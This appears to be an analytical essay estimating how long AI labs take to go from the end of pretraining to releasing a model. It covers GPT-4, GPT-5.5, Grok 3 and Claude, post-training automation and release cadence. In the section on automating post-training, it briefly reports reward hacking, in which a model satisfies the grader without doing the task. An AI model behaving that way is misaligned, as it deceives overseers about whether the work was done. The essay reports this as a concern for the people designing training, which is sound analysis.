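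Amodei made the remark while arguing that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had matched American models only after a delay of 7 to 10 months. An earlier training date for Sonnet made that delay look longer. He knew the true dates, so the remark is probably accurate, but he had no reason to be precise about when training ended. It can support a claim that Anthropic took less time than OpenAI had with GPT-4, but not a particular number of days.

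### Comparing the same stage

If every interval starts at the end of pretraining, only GPT-4, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 can be compared, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a doubtful fifth. All the later models except the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took less time than GPT-4, which took 195 to 225 days. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is fairly good, and it was 16 to 75 days faster than GPT-4 (8% to 33%). Two years after OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, its next very large base model still took five or six months to go from the end of pretraining to release. The larger reductions come from Grok 3 and GPT-5.5, but there is no comparable 2023 figure for xAI, and the date when GPT-5.5's pretraining ended is uncertain.

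The interval declines more steadily when measured from the date people outside the lab first had access. Nathan Labenz had access to GPT-4 by about the end of September 2022, at least 165 days before general release. The interval was 64 to 73 days for GPT-4o, counting to the launch of its text and image features, 28 days for GPT-5, and 21 days for GPT-5.5. These starting dates are also more reliable than most, because they largely come from companies or testers who recorded them.

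But the figures don't all measure the first outsider's access. GPT-4's comes from a person who happened to describe the programme in detail. Those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each come from a single organisation whose dates are public, and others may have had the models earlier. OpenAI names several other groups that tested GPT-5.5, including the US and British government institutes, but doesn't give their dates. One of these groups, Apollo Research, compared a near-final version with an earlier checkpoint, so OpenAI gave at least some testers the model at more than one stage of development. The true interval for GPT-5.5 could be much longer than 21 days.

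Even a real decline in this measure could mean either that OpenAI is finishing models faster once testers have them or that it is giving testers access later in the process. If OpenAI keeps a model for three months before sharing it with testers and releases it three weeks after that, the outside-access interval is three weeks, but the public waited almost four months.

The available dates don't show that the time from final checkpoint to release has shortened since GPT-4 came out in 2023. OpenAI's documents establish only that it had GPT-4's final version for at least four days before release. OpenAI gives no date for GPT-5.5's final version, but it probably completed that version after giving SecureBio the first of the two checkpoints. That would mean it had the final version for at most about three weeks before release.

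It would be useful to compare models from the start of internal deployment, but OpenAI has never published that date for GPT-4. OpenAI used a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5 internally before launch. It mentions this only because it replayed some employees' coding sessions to look for misbehaviour, and it doesn't say when those sessions took place. There is no figure from 2022 or 2023 to compare with Anthropic's 42 days for Claude Mythos Preview.

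### One old model against a mixed group of new ones

The argument that the interval between training and release has shortened relies on GPT-4 as its only early example. One model can't show what was normal in 2022 and 2023, or how much the interval varied. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT while it was still tuning GPT-4, which was unlikely to happen in the same way again. If GPT-4's interval was unusually long for its time, an ordinary model from 2026 would look fast even if the typical interval hadn't changed.

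Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 launched nine days apart, but GPT-4.5 took at least three times as long to go from the end of pretraining to release, and possibly more than four times as long. Because the launches were so close together, the difference can't be explained by one company working in a later era of AI development. Variation this large is enough to account for much of the apparent change between GPT-4 and later models.

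The trend also depends on which models are compared. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 39 to 48 days, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, took at least 30, so those two show little clear change. At OpenAI alone, the time fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to between five and six for GPT-4.5, and then to between one and four for GPT-5.5. The OpenAI comparison is more informative because it keeps the company constant, though it contains only three models.

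It also restricts the comparison to new base models. GPT-4 was one, and Kan and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5. Some of the releases between those two may have shared a base, but OpenAI hasn't said which. Including revisions of an existing base model can distort the result in either direction.

The time from the end of pretraining to release is long for a revision because its base is old. The time from the first outside test to release may be much shorter than for a new base model, because the lab already knows how to tune the old base and has most of its tests and safeguards ready. A table that mixes new models with revisions, and counts the revisions from a late stage, will therefore show release times getting shorter even if new base models take as long as ever.

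The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how an old base can lengthen the interval. If Anthropic made both from the same base, the second version's interval is 124 days longer only because it came out 124 days later. The 117 days for o3 also don't measure the time needed to develop a new base model. OpenAI built its reasoning models by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and when it finished pretraining o3's base isn't public. The same problem will arise with GPT-5.5 if more models follow from Spud, because the interval since pretraining will grow with each release.

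### Which intervals become public?

Labs rarely announce that they have finished pretraining, and they usually choose when to do so. When Musk posted that Grok 3 had finished pretraining, he also said the model was "coming soon". When Altman told staff that Spud had finished, he promised a strong model within weeks. Executives have much less reason to mention that pretraining is complete when the result is disappointing or the launch is far away. Short intervals are therefore more likely to become public than long ones, so the known examples probably understate the average.

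A table of times to release leaves out models that were never released, however long the lab kept them. NDTV reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger relative of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that it improved on the previous Opus by less than its size and cost should have allowed. By October 2024, Anthropic had removed a notice of the upcoming model from its website, and it never released a model under that name.

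The most recent models present a related problem, because the slow ones are still unreleased. In an invented example, a lab finishes pretraining one model at the end of every month for a year. It releases the models from odd-numbered months after one month and the rest after nine, so the true average is five months. By the end of December, the public has seen all six fast models but only one slow one, which finished pretraining in February and came out in November. The average for those seven is just over two months. An observer with accurate dates for every released model would still think the lab was more than twice as fast as it is.

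This affects figures from 2026 more than those from 2024, since most models from 2024 have since been released or replaced. GPT-5.5 would still be an example of a fairly quick release even if slower models remained unreleased, but it can't show how common quick releases have become.

Long intervals sometimes become public, which limits the bias. Reporters found out about Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, because it was in trouble, so its interval of five or six months is better documented than most of the short ones. OpenAI publicised the months it had spent on GPT-4 as evidence of care, and GPT-4 became the standard example largely for that reason. This may also have affected the comparison, since GPT-4 might not have become the baseline if its interval had been short and unpublicised.

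### How much shortening remains

The best-supported finding is that GPT-5.5 took less time than GPT-4 from the end of pretraining to release. This would be false only if OpenAI finished pretraining by early October 2025 and Altman waited until late March to tell all his staff, or if The Information misreported the memo, and both are unlikely. The reduction was probably at least three months and at the extreme may have been six, from seven months to one, but the date GPT-5.5 finished pretraining is too uncertain for a more exact figure.

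It is harder to say whether OpenAI as a whole has become faster. GPT-5.5 was clearly faster than GPT-4, but GPT-4.5, released just over a year before GPT-5.5, was only modestly faster. The interval shrank with each of these new base models, though with only three models, that could easily be chance. The time from first outside access to release has also fallen, which adds some support, especially because the decline includes GPT-4o and GPT-5. However, OpenAI could have shortened that time just by bringing testers in later.

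The evidence that closed labs in general now release models sooner after training is weak. Grok 3 was released quickly, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably was too, but this comparison has no dated models from xAI or Anthropic for 2022 or 2023, so both labs may always have worked at that speed. It has no usable interval for Google DeepMind. Later in 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and OpenAI delayed one of its Astra models, so even the companies with fast examples haven't moved steadily towards shorter waits.

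The change to be explained is therefore smaller than it appears from the headline figures. At least one lab can now turn a new base model into a public product in perhaps one to four months, down from more than six. There is no good evidence that every lab does so, or that the time between the final checkpoint and release has changed.

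## Has faster post-training shortened the wait?

Labs can now do much of post-training without waiting for people. This could explain why GPT-5.5 probably reached the public one to four months after pretraining, while GPT-4 took more than six. But closed labs rarely publish how long post-training takes, and they have been adding work to it as well as speeding it up.

### Where the 2022 method waited for people

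OpenAI published its post-training method five months before it finished pretraining GPT-4. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The paper describes the same main steps that OpenAI used for GPT-4 and shows how much human work they took for InstructGPT.

OpenAI began with human demonstrations. It hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the fine-tuning data.

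Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saved time because ordering four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ordering nine gives 36.

OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

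The score then served as the reward in reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. A penalty kept the model close to the fine-tuned version, because a model that is optimized too strongly for the score starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Finally, contractors rated the new model's answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI could then start another round by collecting rankings of the new model's answers, training a new reward model on them and repeating the reinforcement learning.

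People do the writing, ranking and rating, while the reward model and the reinforcement learning mainly need computers. The human work can easily take weeks. Assuming that ranking one set of answers takes ten minutes and each contractor works 30 hours a week, 40 people would need about four and a half weeks to complete 33,000 rankings.

Some rounds had a shorter wait. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so they didn't collect a full new set each time. OpenAI also had GPT-4 grade refusals against a written rubric during its own post-training. Because that post-training was already partly automated, later automation can explain less of any shortening of the wait.

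### What labs can now automate

Programs can supply many of the rewards. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025) on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, and on software tasks where the company ran the model's code to see whether it worked. A second model scored creative writing and other work with no checkable answer. Neither kind of reward requires a contractor to read each answer.

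Models can also write the training data. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used their output to teach the final model. A lab with enough chips can train such specialists at the same time, so six fields needn't take six times as long as one. DeepSeek again trained separate specialists and merged them for its V4 models in 2026.

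Teaching a model to act as an agent requires environments, which are simulated computer systems or workplaces where it attempts a task and a grader checks the result. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 of these for V3.2, with 85,000 prompts. A lab can reuse them for its next model. MiniMax, for example, used a system it had already built to generate 41 kinds of logic problems for M1.

Automatic tests shorten the end of each round of post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. After fine-tuning the largest model, the team needed about 12 hours to evaluate the candidate checkpoints, merge them and confirm the result. Coding agents can save more time between rounds by writing the code for an experiment, starting it and monitoring it for failures.

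People still do a lot of the work. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments. A leading concern was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task, and preventing it takes extensive trial and error. Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026). Some of the human effort has probably moved from ranking answers to building and repairing tasks. A lab can do that during pretraining, in which case it doesn't add to the wait afterwards.

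Programs are also better at checking a proof than at judging whether an answer is useful to the person who asked. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a post-training researcher at the company, covers a move in 2026 from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility". As labs train more for that kind of usefulness, they can rely less on verifiable rewards, which are the fastest type.

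### How much time could automation save?

A simple formula for the length of post-training is:

time = rounds × (data collection + training + evaluation) + final review

The table applies it to five imaginary labs. All the numbers are assumptions, and the first total falls within GPT-4's 195 to 225 days by design.

| Imaginary lab | Rounds | Data collection, days | Training, days | Evaluation, days | Final review, days | Total, days |
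|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People supply the data and ratings | 6 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 210 |
| Models and programs supply most of them | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 84 |
| Automated, with longer reinforcement learning | 6 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 30 | 144 |
| Automated, with more rounds | 14 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 156 |
| Not automated, but with the method worked out in advance | 2 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 90 |

Automation saves 126 days here. It also raises the final review's share of the total time from 14% to 36%, which gives a lab that wants to release even sooner more reason to shorten the review. But a lab can instead use the saved time to improve the model. Longer reinforcement learning takes up 60 of the 126 days, and eight extra rounds take up 72.

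The last lab has automated nothing and still finishes in 90 days, because it settled most of its choices on earlier or smaller models and needs only two rounds. The automated lab took 84 days, so an outsider who knew only the totals couldn't tell which of the two had automated. A short interval is therefore poor evidence of faster rounds.

In the formula, each step starts only after the previous one ends, but real labs overlap the steps. They can collect data for the next round of training during the current one, and prepare tasks before pretraining ends. Both shorten the wait without making any single step faster.

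### Timings from open models

Some developers that publish their models also publish their training times, and Ettinger and colleagues give the most complete account. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine.

The team spent two of the nine days on fine-tuning, running four versions in parallel with different settings. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each set of these runs took about 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the stage over several days. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical faults.

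Two other reports give times for reinforcement learning alone. MiniMax completed M1's full run in three weeks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of training models to write code and use tools, reports single runs of 16 to 44 hours on models with 32 billion weights. For the tool-using model, the researchers first did two preparatory rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Each reinforcement-learning run in those rounds took about 18 hours, as long as a final run.

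| Model | What the time covers | Time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | All post-training | About 9 days | Cluster of 1,024 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Extra reinforcement learning after Olmo 3's release | 21 days | 224 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Full reinforcement-learning run | 3 weeks | 512 |
| 32-billion-weight models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* | One reinforcement-learning run | 16 to 44 hours | 256 |

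These times suggest that post-training computation can take only days or weeks, so a lab with its data and methods ready doesn't need six months. They make it somewhat more plausible that OpenAI had a nearly final GPT-5.5 within sixteen days of the memo about pretraining, although M1's reinforcement learning alone took longer.

The figures leave out most of the preparation. Ettinger and colleagues developed their method on models with 7 billion weights or fewer before quickly applying it to the larger one, so the nine days don't include the research. MiniMax had to work out why M1's rewards weren't rising, and traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that final training runs used only a minority of the computing power used for research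 and development at each of three companies, including MiniMax.

Closed labs have more chips and larger staffs, which can speed up post-training. But they also train larger models for more uses and have to prepare them for hundreds of millions of customers, which can slow it down. The timings for open models are all from 2025 and 2026. Without similar timings from 2022, they show that post-training can be fast now, but not how much faster it has become.

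### Three days of agent work for each human day

In September 2026, OpenAI published a figure that seems to show a large acceleration. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used "3.1 agent-workdays of effort" for each human workday in mid-August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this effort as output, reporting that the company's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day its human researchers work.

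OpenAI's figure measures how long its agents ran, regardless of how good their work was. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day and notes that many agents can run at the same time. If a researcher starts four agents on the same bug and three of them spend eight hours on the wrong idea, all four still add a full workday to the total.

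It also covers the whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and doesn't separate post-training from other research. Even very productive agents can't make a three-week training run finish in one week unless they find a more efficient method or more chips. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

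The timing also makes it hard to use the 3.1 figure to explain the known intervals. Agents' total running time was below that of human labour before June 2026, and GPT-5.5 came out in April. Agents probably helped with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reached the level of use described by the figure only after releasing that model.

OpenAI gives some better evidence that agents save time. Teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Experiments have probably become faster, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many days this saves between pretraining and release.

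### Reinforcement learning uses more computing power

Post-training now uses much more computation than it did when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts post-training at 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), about 0.2% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining. That figure apparently leaves out the training of the R1 reasoning models, whose skills DeepSeek passed on to V3. A year later, DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

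The change looks smaller when these shares are converted into days. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips, which works out to about 54 days. On the same cluster, 5,000 GPU-hours would take less than two and a half hours, and 10% of pretraining would take about five and a half days. Increasing the share fiftyfold would therefore add less than a week, provided the work spread evenly over all the chips. If post-training used as much computation as pretraining, it would add almost two months.

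Reinforcement learning often doesn't spread well across more chips. A reasoning model has to write out long answers before it can learn from them, and MiniMax says generating these answers is often the main bottleneck. For Olmo 3.1, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days to improve on a model whose entire post-training had taken nine days, though they used fewer chips for the extra work.

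Some developers have gone well past 10%. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing firm's blog post, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed using more computing power for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than for its base model's pretraining. The post says that the leading labs have made the same shift, but Cursor's disclosure doesn't show that they have. OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, its first reasoning model. That is rapid growth, but it doesn't show what share of the total went to reinforcement learning.

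Not every developer has moved in this direction. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 17,205 GPU-hours of fine-tuning for the released model and only 763 of reinforcement learning, about 1.4% of all the training it lists. But there is reason to expect reinforcement learning's share to rise at labs with large budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested ways of dividing fixed amounts of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak base model. As the budget grew, the best results came from giving reinforcement learning a larger share.

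This growth may soon slow. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the benefit of using 100 times more computation to answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Such increases were feasible when labs started from a very low base, but he expects them to become impractical. Epoch AI replies that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. For example, MiniMax's training algorithm matched the results of an earlier one in half as many steps. Labs could use such gains to shorten post-training or to train further in the same time.

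A deadline may decide between those two uses, as the case of GPT-5 suggests. The model used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI argues that this was because OpenAI, under strong market pressure, scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. Going further would have required more experiments, time or data than the company had. If that is right, post-training lasted as long as the schedule allowed, and its length doesn't show how efficient it was.

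The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. GPT-4o launched 451 days before GPT-5, so if the claim is right, GPT-5 came out more than 451 days after its pretraining ended, over twice the interval for GPT-4. Most of that time would reflect the age of the base model, and the post-training specific to GPT-5 may still have been short.

### How well the evidence supports this cause

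GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that better methods don't guarantee a short wait. OpenAI took five or six months to release it after pretraining, almost as long as it had taken with GPT-4. The company demonstrated o3 during that time, so it already knew how to run large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was unusually large and disappointing, though, so it may have needed more work than most models.

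Faster post-training is a better explanation for GPT-5.5, since OpenAI could draw on more than another year of experience with reinforcement learning. But a method worked out in advance, tasks prepared during pretraining or a firm deadline could have produced the same dates. OpenAI hasn't published how many rounds of post-training GPT-4 or GPT-5.5 went through or how long each round took, so outsiders can't directly measure whether the process got faster.

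There is good evidence that faster post-training makes an interval of one to four months possible, but only weak evidence that it is the main reason for the interval. The open models show that the computation can fit into a few weeks, and automation removes delays that were unavoidable with the 2022 method. But a lab can use the time saved either to release sooner or to train for longer, and post-training speed alone doesn't explain why OpenAI would choose the earlier release.

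## Do continuous releases shorten the wait or only the gap between launches?

The gap between launches at closed labs is much shorter than it was in 2023, largely because labs now release several revisions of one base model. These revisions bring individual improvements to the public sooner, but they aren't evidence that a new base model spends less time between pretraining and release.

### How one base model becomes several releases

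In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from before the launch of GPT-5.5, Brockman describes a new base model as the foundation for OpenAI's later improvements. OpenAI planned to do "much more" of each training step after the launch, so Brockman saw GPT-5.5 as an early version of later models.

New methods for training reasoning models made this approach worthwhile. Labs once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. From around September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and a lab could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. A lab could therefore improve an existing base model several times before training a new one.

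The table shows the main releases in the GPT-5 series. The dates and scores come from Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score from any lab has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 |
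| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 |

Outsiders can only guess which of these models share a base. Brockman calls GPT-5.5 a new base, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that it is OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. The newsletter AI Central also reports that each earlier 5.x version added post-training to the same base. Neither publication explains where its information came from.

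Some observers guess instead that GPT-5.2 already had a new base. OpenAI moved the knowledge cutoff from 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.1 to 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, and raised the price by 40%. The two models also show different patterns of accuracy on recent events. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a lab can train an old base on newer data and can raise prices for many reasons. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 have the same cutoff as GPT-5.2, so all three probably share a base, whichever guess is right.

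The time between pretraining and release for GPT-5.4 depends on which guess about its base model is right. If the GPT-5 series uses GPT-4o's base, as SemiAnalysis claims, pretraining ended more than 661 days before GPT-5.4 came out. If OpenAI pretrained a new base on data up to 31 August 2025, pretraining ended at most 186 days before. GPT-5.4 came out 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, but that measures only the gap between launches.

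Revisions look quick because people tend to count them in this last way. A lab that revises a model starts from a recent checkpoint that already follows instructions, writes code and refuses harmful requests. It trains that checkpoint further, tests the result and releases it.

Suppose a lab finishes pretraining a base model on 1 January, releases the first version on 1 June, and releases revisions on 20 July and 7 September. The three releases come 151, 200 and 249 days after pretraining ended. If an observer instead counts each revision from the previous launch, the intervals are 151, 49 and 49 days. The lab then appears three times faster, even though it has prepared only one base model and these dates are no evidence that it will prepare the next one more quickly.

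### How much more often do labs launch models?

The investment firm ARK has calculated the median gap between launches at OpenAI and Anthropic for each year. The recount below uses Epoch AI's release dates and includes OpenAI's full-size models with a new name or number, and each Anthropic model that was the company's flagship at launch. Each gap counts toward the year in which it ends.

| Year | OpenAI, ARK | OpenAI, recount | Anthropic, ARK | Anthropic, recount |
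|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 170.5 days | 170.5 days | 126 days | 126 days |
| 2024 | 84.5 | 122 | 168 | 112 |
| 2025 | 58 | 59 | 75 | 75 |
| 2026, to April | 49 | 49 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| 2026, to early September | | 56 | | 70 |

Epoch AI's list starts in 2023, so the recount adds ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and the first Claude (14 March 2023). It also dates GPT-4 Turbo to 6 November 2023, when OpenAI announced it, instead of January 2024, the date Epoch AI uses.

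ARK's count and the recount agree closely except in 2024, when including or omitting a single model changes the median substantially. ARK's 168 days for Anthropic is exactly what results from counting only one release between Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, but there were two, Claude 3 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Counting both reduces the median by a third and removes Anthropic's apparent slowdown that year. For OpenAI, adding the small model GPT-4o mini to the recount lowers the 2024 median from 122 days to 81, close to ARK's figure.

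The samples are also tiny. In the recount, each median for 2023 comes from only two gaps, and OpenAI's figure for early 2026 comes from three.

Launches became much more frequent between 2023 and 2025, but the rate has changed little since. With the later launches included, the median gaps between launches in 2026 are only three to five days shorter than in 2025. The investor Tunguz counted the major labs' releases each month and also found no upward trend after November 2025. Large improvements in the best available model came only about every three and a half months.

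Over a longer period, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun releasing major models more often. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six, or one every 61 days, and OpenAI released five, or one every 73 days. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google's stayed flat until a burst in the spring of 2026. SwiftAlerts was testing the idea that labs should launch models faster if their AI speeds up their own research. It acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to launch more often could produce the same pattern.

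SwiftAlerts leaves out minor releases but counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as major. One method in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is stricter and counts only models that beat every earlier model. Under that method, Anthropic has no releases in 2025, although it launched five flagships that year.

Counting more releases as launches shortens the average gap between them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in between (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). The average gap was at most 25 days if every launch counts, but 75 days if only launches of the top model, Astra, count.

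### Launching faster by preparing more models at once

GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026) called this "an extremely fast turnaround" in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. But GPT-5.5 took longer than 49 days to build. Only 19 days after GPT-5.4's launch, Altman told staff that GPT-5.5's pretraining had finished, so pretraining had almost certainly begun before GPT-5.4 came out. Brockman said the model drew on perhaps two years of research.

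A lab can launch models more often without preparing any of them faster, as long as it prepares more of them at once. At a steady rate:

models in preparation = interval ÷ gap between launches

Suppose a lab launches a model every 49 days and prepares each one for 225 days. The models in preparation today will launch over the next 225 days, so there are about 4.6 of them (225 ÷ 49). The table applies the same calculation to OpenAI's median gaps between launches in 2023 and early 2026.

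| Interval from pretraining to release | Models in preparation, 170.5-day gaps | Models in preparation, 49-day gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 225 days | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 120 days | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A value of 0.6 means that the lab has one model in preparation for 30 days out of every 49 and none for the other 19. OpenAI could therefore have gone from its 2023 launch rate to its 2026 rate without shortening the interval between training and release, by raising the number of models in preparation from 1.3 to 4.6. It could also have kept about one model in preparation and cut the interval to around two months. The launch dates would be the same either way, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many models it has in preparation.

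The relation holds for averages, but ARK's figures are medians. This makes a modest difference for OpenAI in early 2026, when the average gap was 44 days and the 225-day interval would have required 5.1 models. The relation also assumes a steady flow, so it is less reliable for a lab that is rapidly increasing its launch rate.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every launch alike. GPT-4's 225-day wait between training and release was for a new base model, while most launches since then have probably been revisions. If OpenAI's new base models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, the gaps between their releases were 426, 290 and 420 days, an average of 379 with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, even if each new base model waited 225 days, OpenAI would have an average of only 0.6 in preparation at any time. If GPT-5.2 also had a new base, the last gap splits into 287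 and 133 days, and OpenAI may have started to release new base models faster.

More frequent launches shorten the wait for improvements that a lab can add to a model it already has. If such an improvement is ready at a random moment and has to go out with the next launch, it waits half the gap between launches on average, which is about 85 days for a gap of 170.5 days and about 25 days for a gap of 49. The public gets the improvement about two months sooner with the shorter gap, even if the lab works no faster. Because this calculation applies only to improvements to existing models, we can learn little from it about the wait for a new base model.

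### When does a release begin?

Many people use a model before its official launch. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to nearly 200 early-access partners, and its *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) quotes several, including an engineer at Nvidia and the head of the coding company Cursor. Goldman reports that the Bank of New York had been testing the model for weeks, alongside early versions of rivals' models. OpenAI's communications staff had used it to analyse six months of speaking requests, and an internal version had helped find a new proof in combinatorics.

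The end of the interval is as debatable as the start. GPT-5.5's general release came 30 days after the memo about pretraining. If a partner received it two weeks before launch, the interval to limited release was 16 days. Counting instead to GPT-5.5 Instant, a much weaker variant that Epoch AI dates to 5 May, gives 42 days.

Partners may also test a different model from the one customers get. Early testers of GPT-6.2 reported that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing its work. According to Keverenge, OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. The date those testers got access ends the wait for an earlier version, not for the one OpenAI launched.

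Public previews make the release date even less clear. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released o1-preview 96 days before the full o1, so o1's interval between training and release is 96 days shorter if measured to the preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates Gemini 3 Pro from its preview. Epoch AI also lists three versions named Gemini 2.5 Pro, released over 66 days in the spring of 2025.

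Even a finished product can have two release dates. Epoch AI dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, 50 days after xAI launched it on 18 February, possibly because outside developers got access later. Using the later date would roughly double the time between the end of Grok 3's pretraining and its release, from 39–48 days to 89–98 days.

Tests on live users can come earlier still, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI can also approximate such a test without releasing the new model, because no user sees its replies. For GPT-5.5, it took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.4, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says it can produce significant errors. The method suits continuous releases, because a lab with a recent model in service has fresh conversations to test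 the next one on.

### How much of the shortening comes from a change in what labs release?

Revisions and smaller variants probably account for nearly all the increase in OpenAI's launch rate. If The Next Web is right about GPT-5.5, the gap between new base models has stayed at roughly 10 to 14 months, while the gap between launches has fallen from almost six months to less than two. If GPT-5.2 had a new base model, this conclusion would be weaker, but revisions would still make up most of the launches.

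The shift to revisions can't explain why GPT-5.5 and Grok 3 took less time than GPT-4, since all three were new base models. The shift matters much more for models such as GPT-5, which may be a revision of an old base and whose 28 days are counted from the first checkpoint an outside tester received.

However, continuous releases may let labs launch a new base model in a less finished state. In 2023, OpenAI's next major launch was likely to be many months away, so any weakness left in GPT-4 might have lasted a long time. A lab that expects to release a revision in seven weeks loses less by launching early and continuing to train. This would shorten the wait for the first model from a new base without speeding up the work.

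The scores for GPT-5.5 and its successor fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored another 2.4 points higher 77 days later. The margins of error overlap, and it is only a guess that GPT-5.6 uses GPT-5.5's base. If it does, OpenAI raised the score about as much by continuing to improve that base as it had by introducing it.

On that assumption, a comparison with GPT-4 could measure the time to GPT-5.6's release instead of GPT-5.5's. That interval is at least 107 days, counting from the memo. If pretraining ended on the last day of 2025, it is 190 days, just short of GPT-4's minimum of 195. This is an upper limit on how much work OpenAI postponed until after GPT-5.5's launch, because GPT-5.5 was good enough to sell and labs can always improve a model further. OpenAI also updated GPT-4 after launch, in June 2023, though Epoch AI gives that version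 a lower score than the original.

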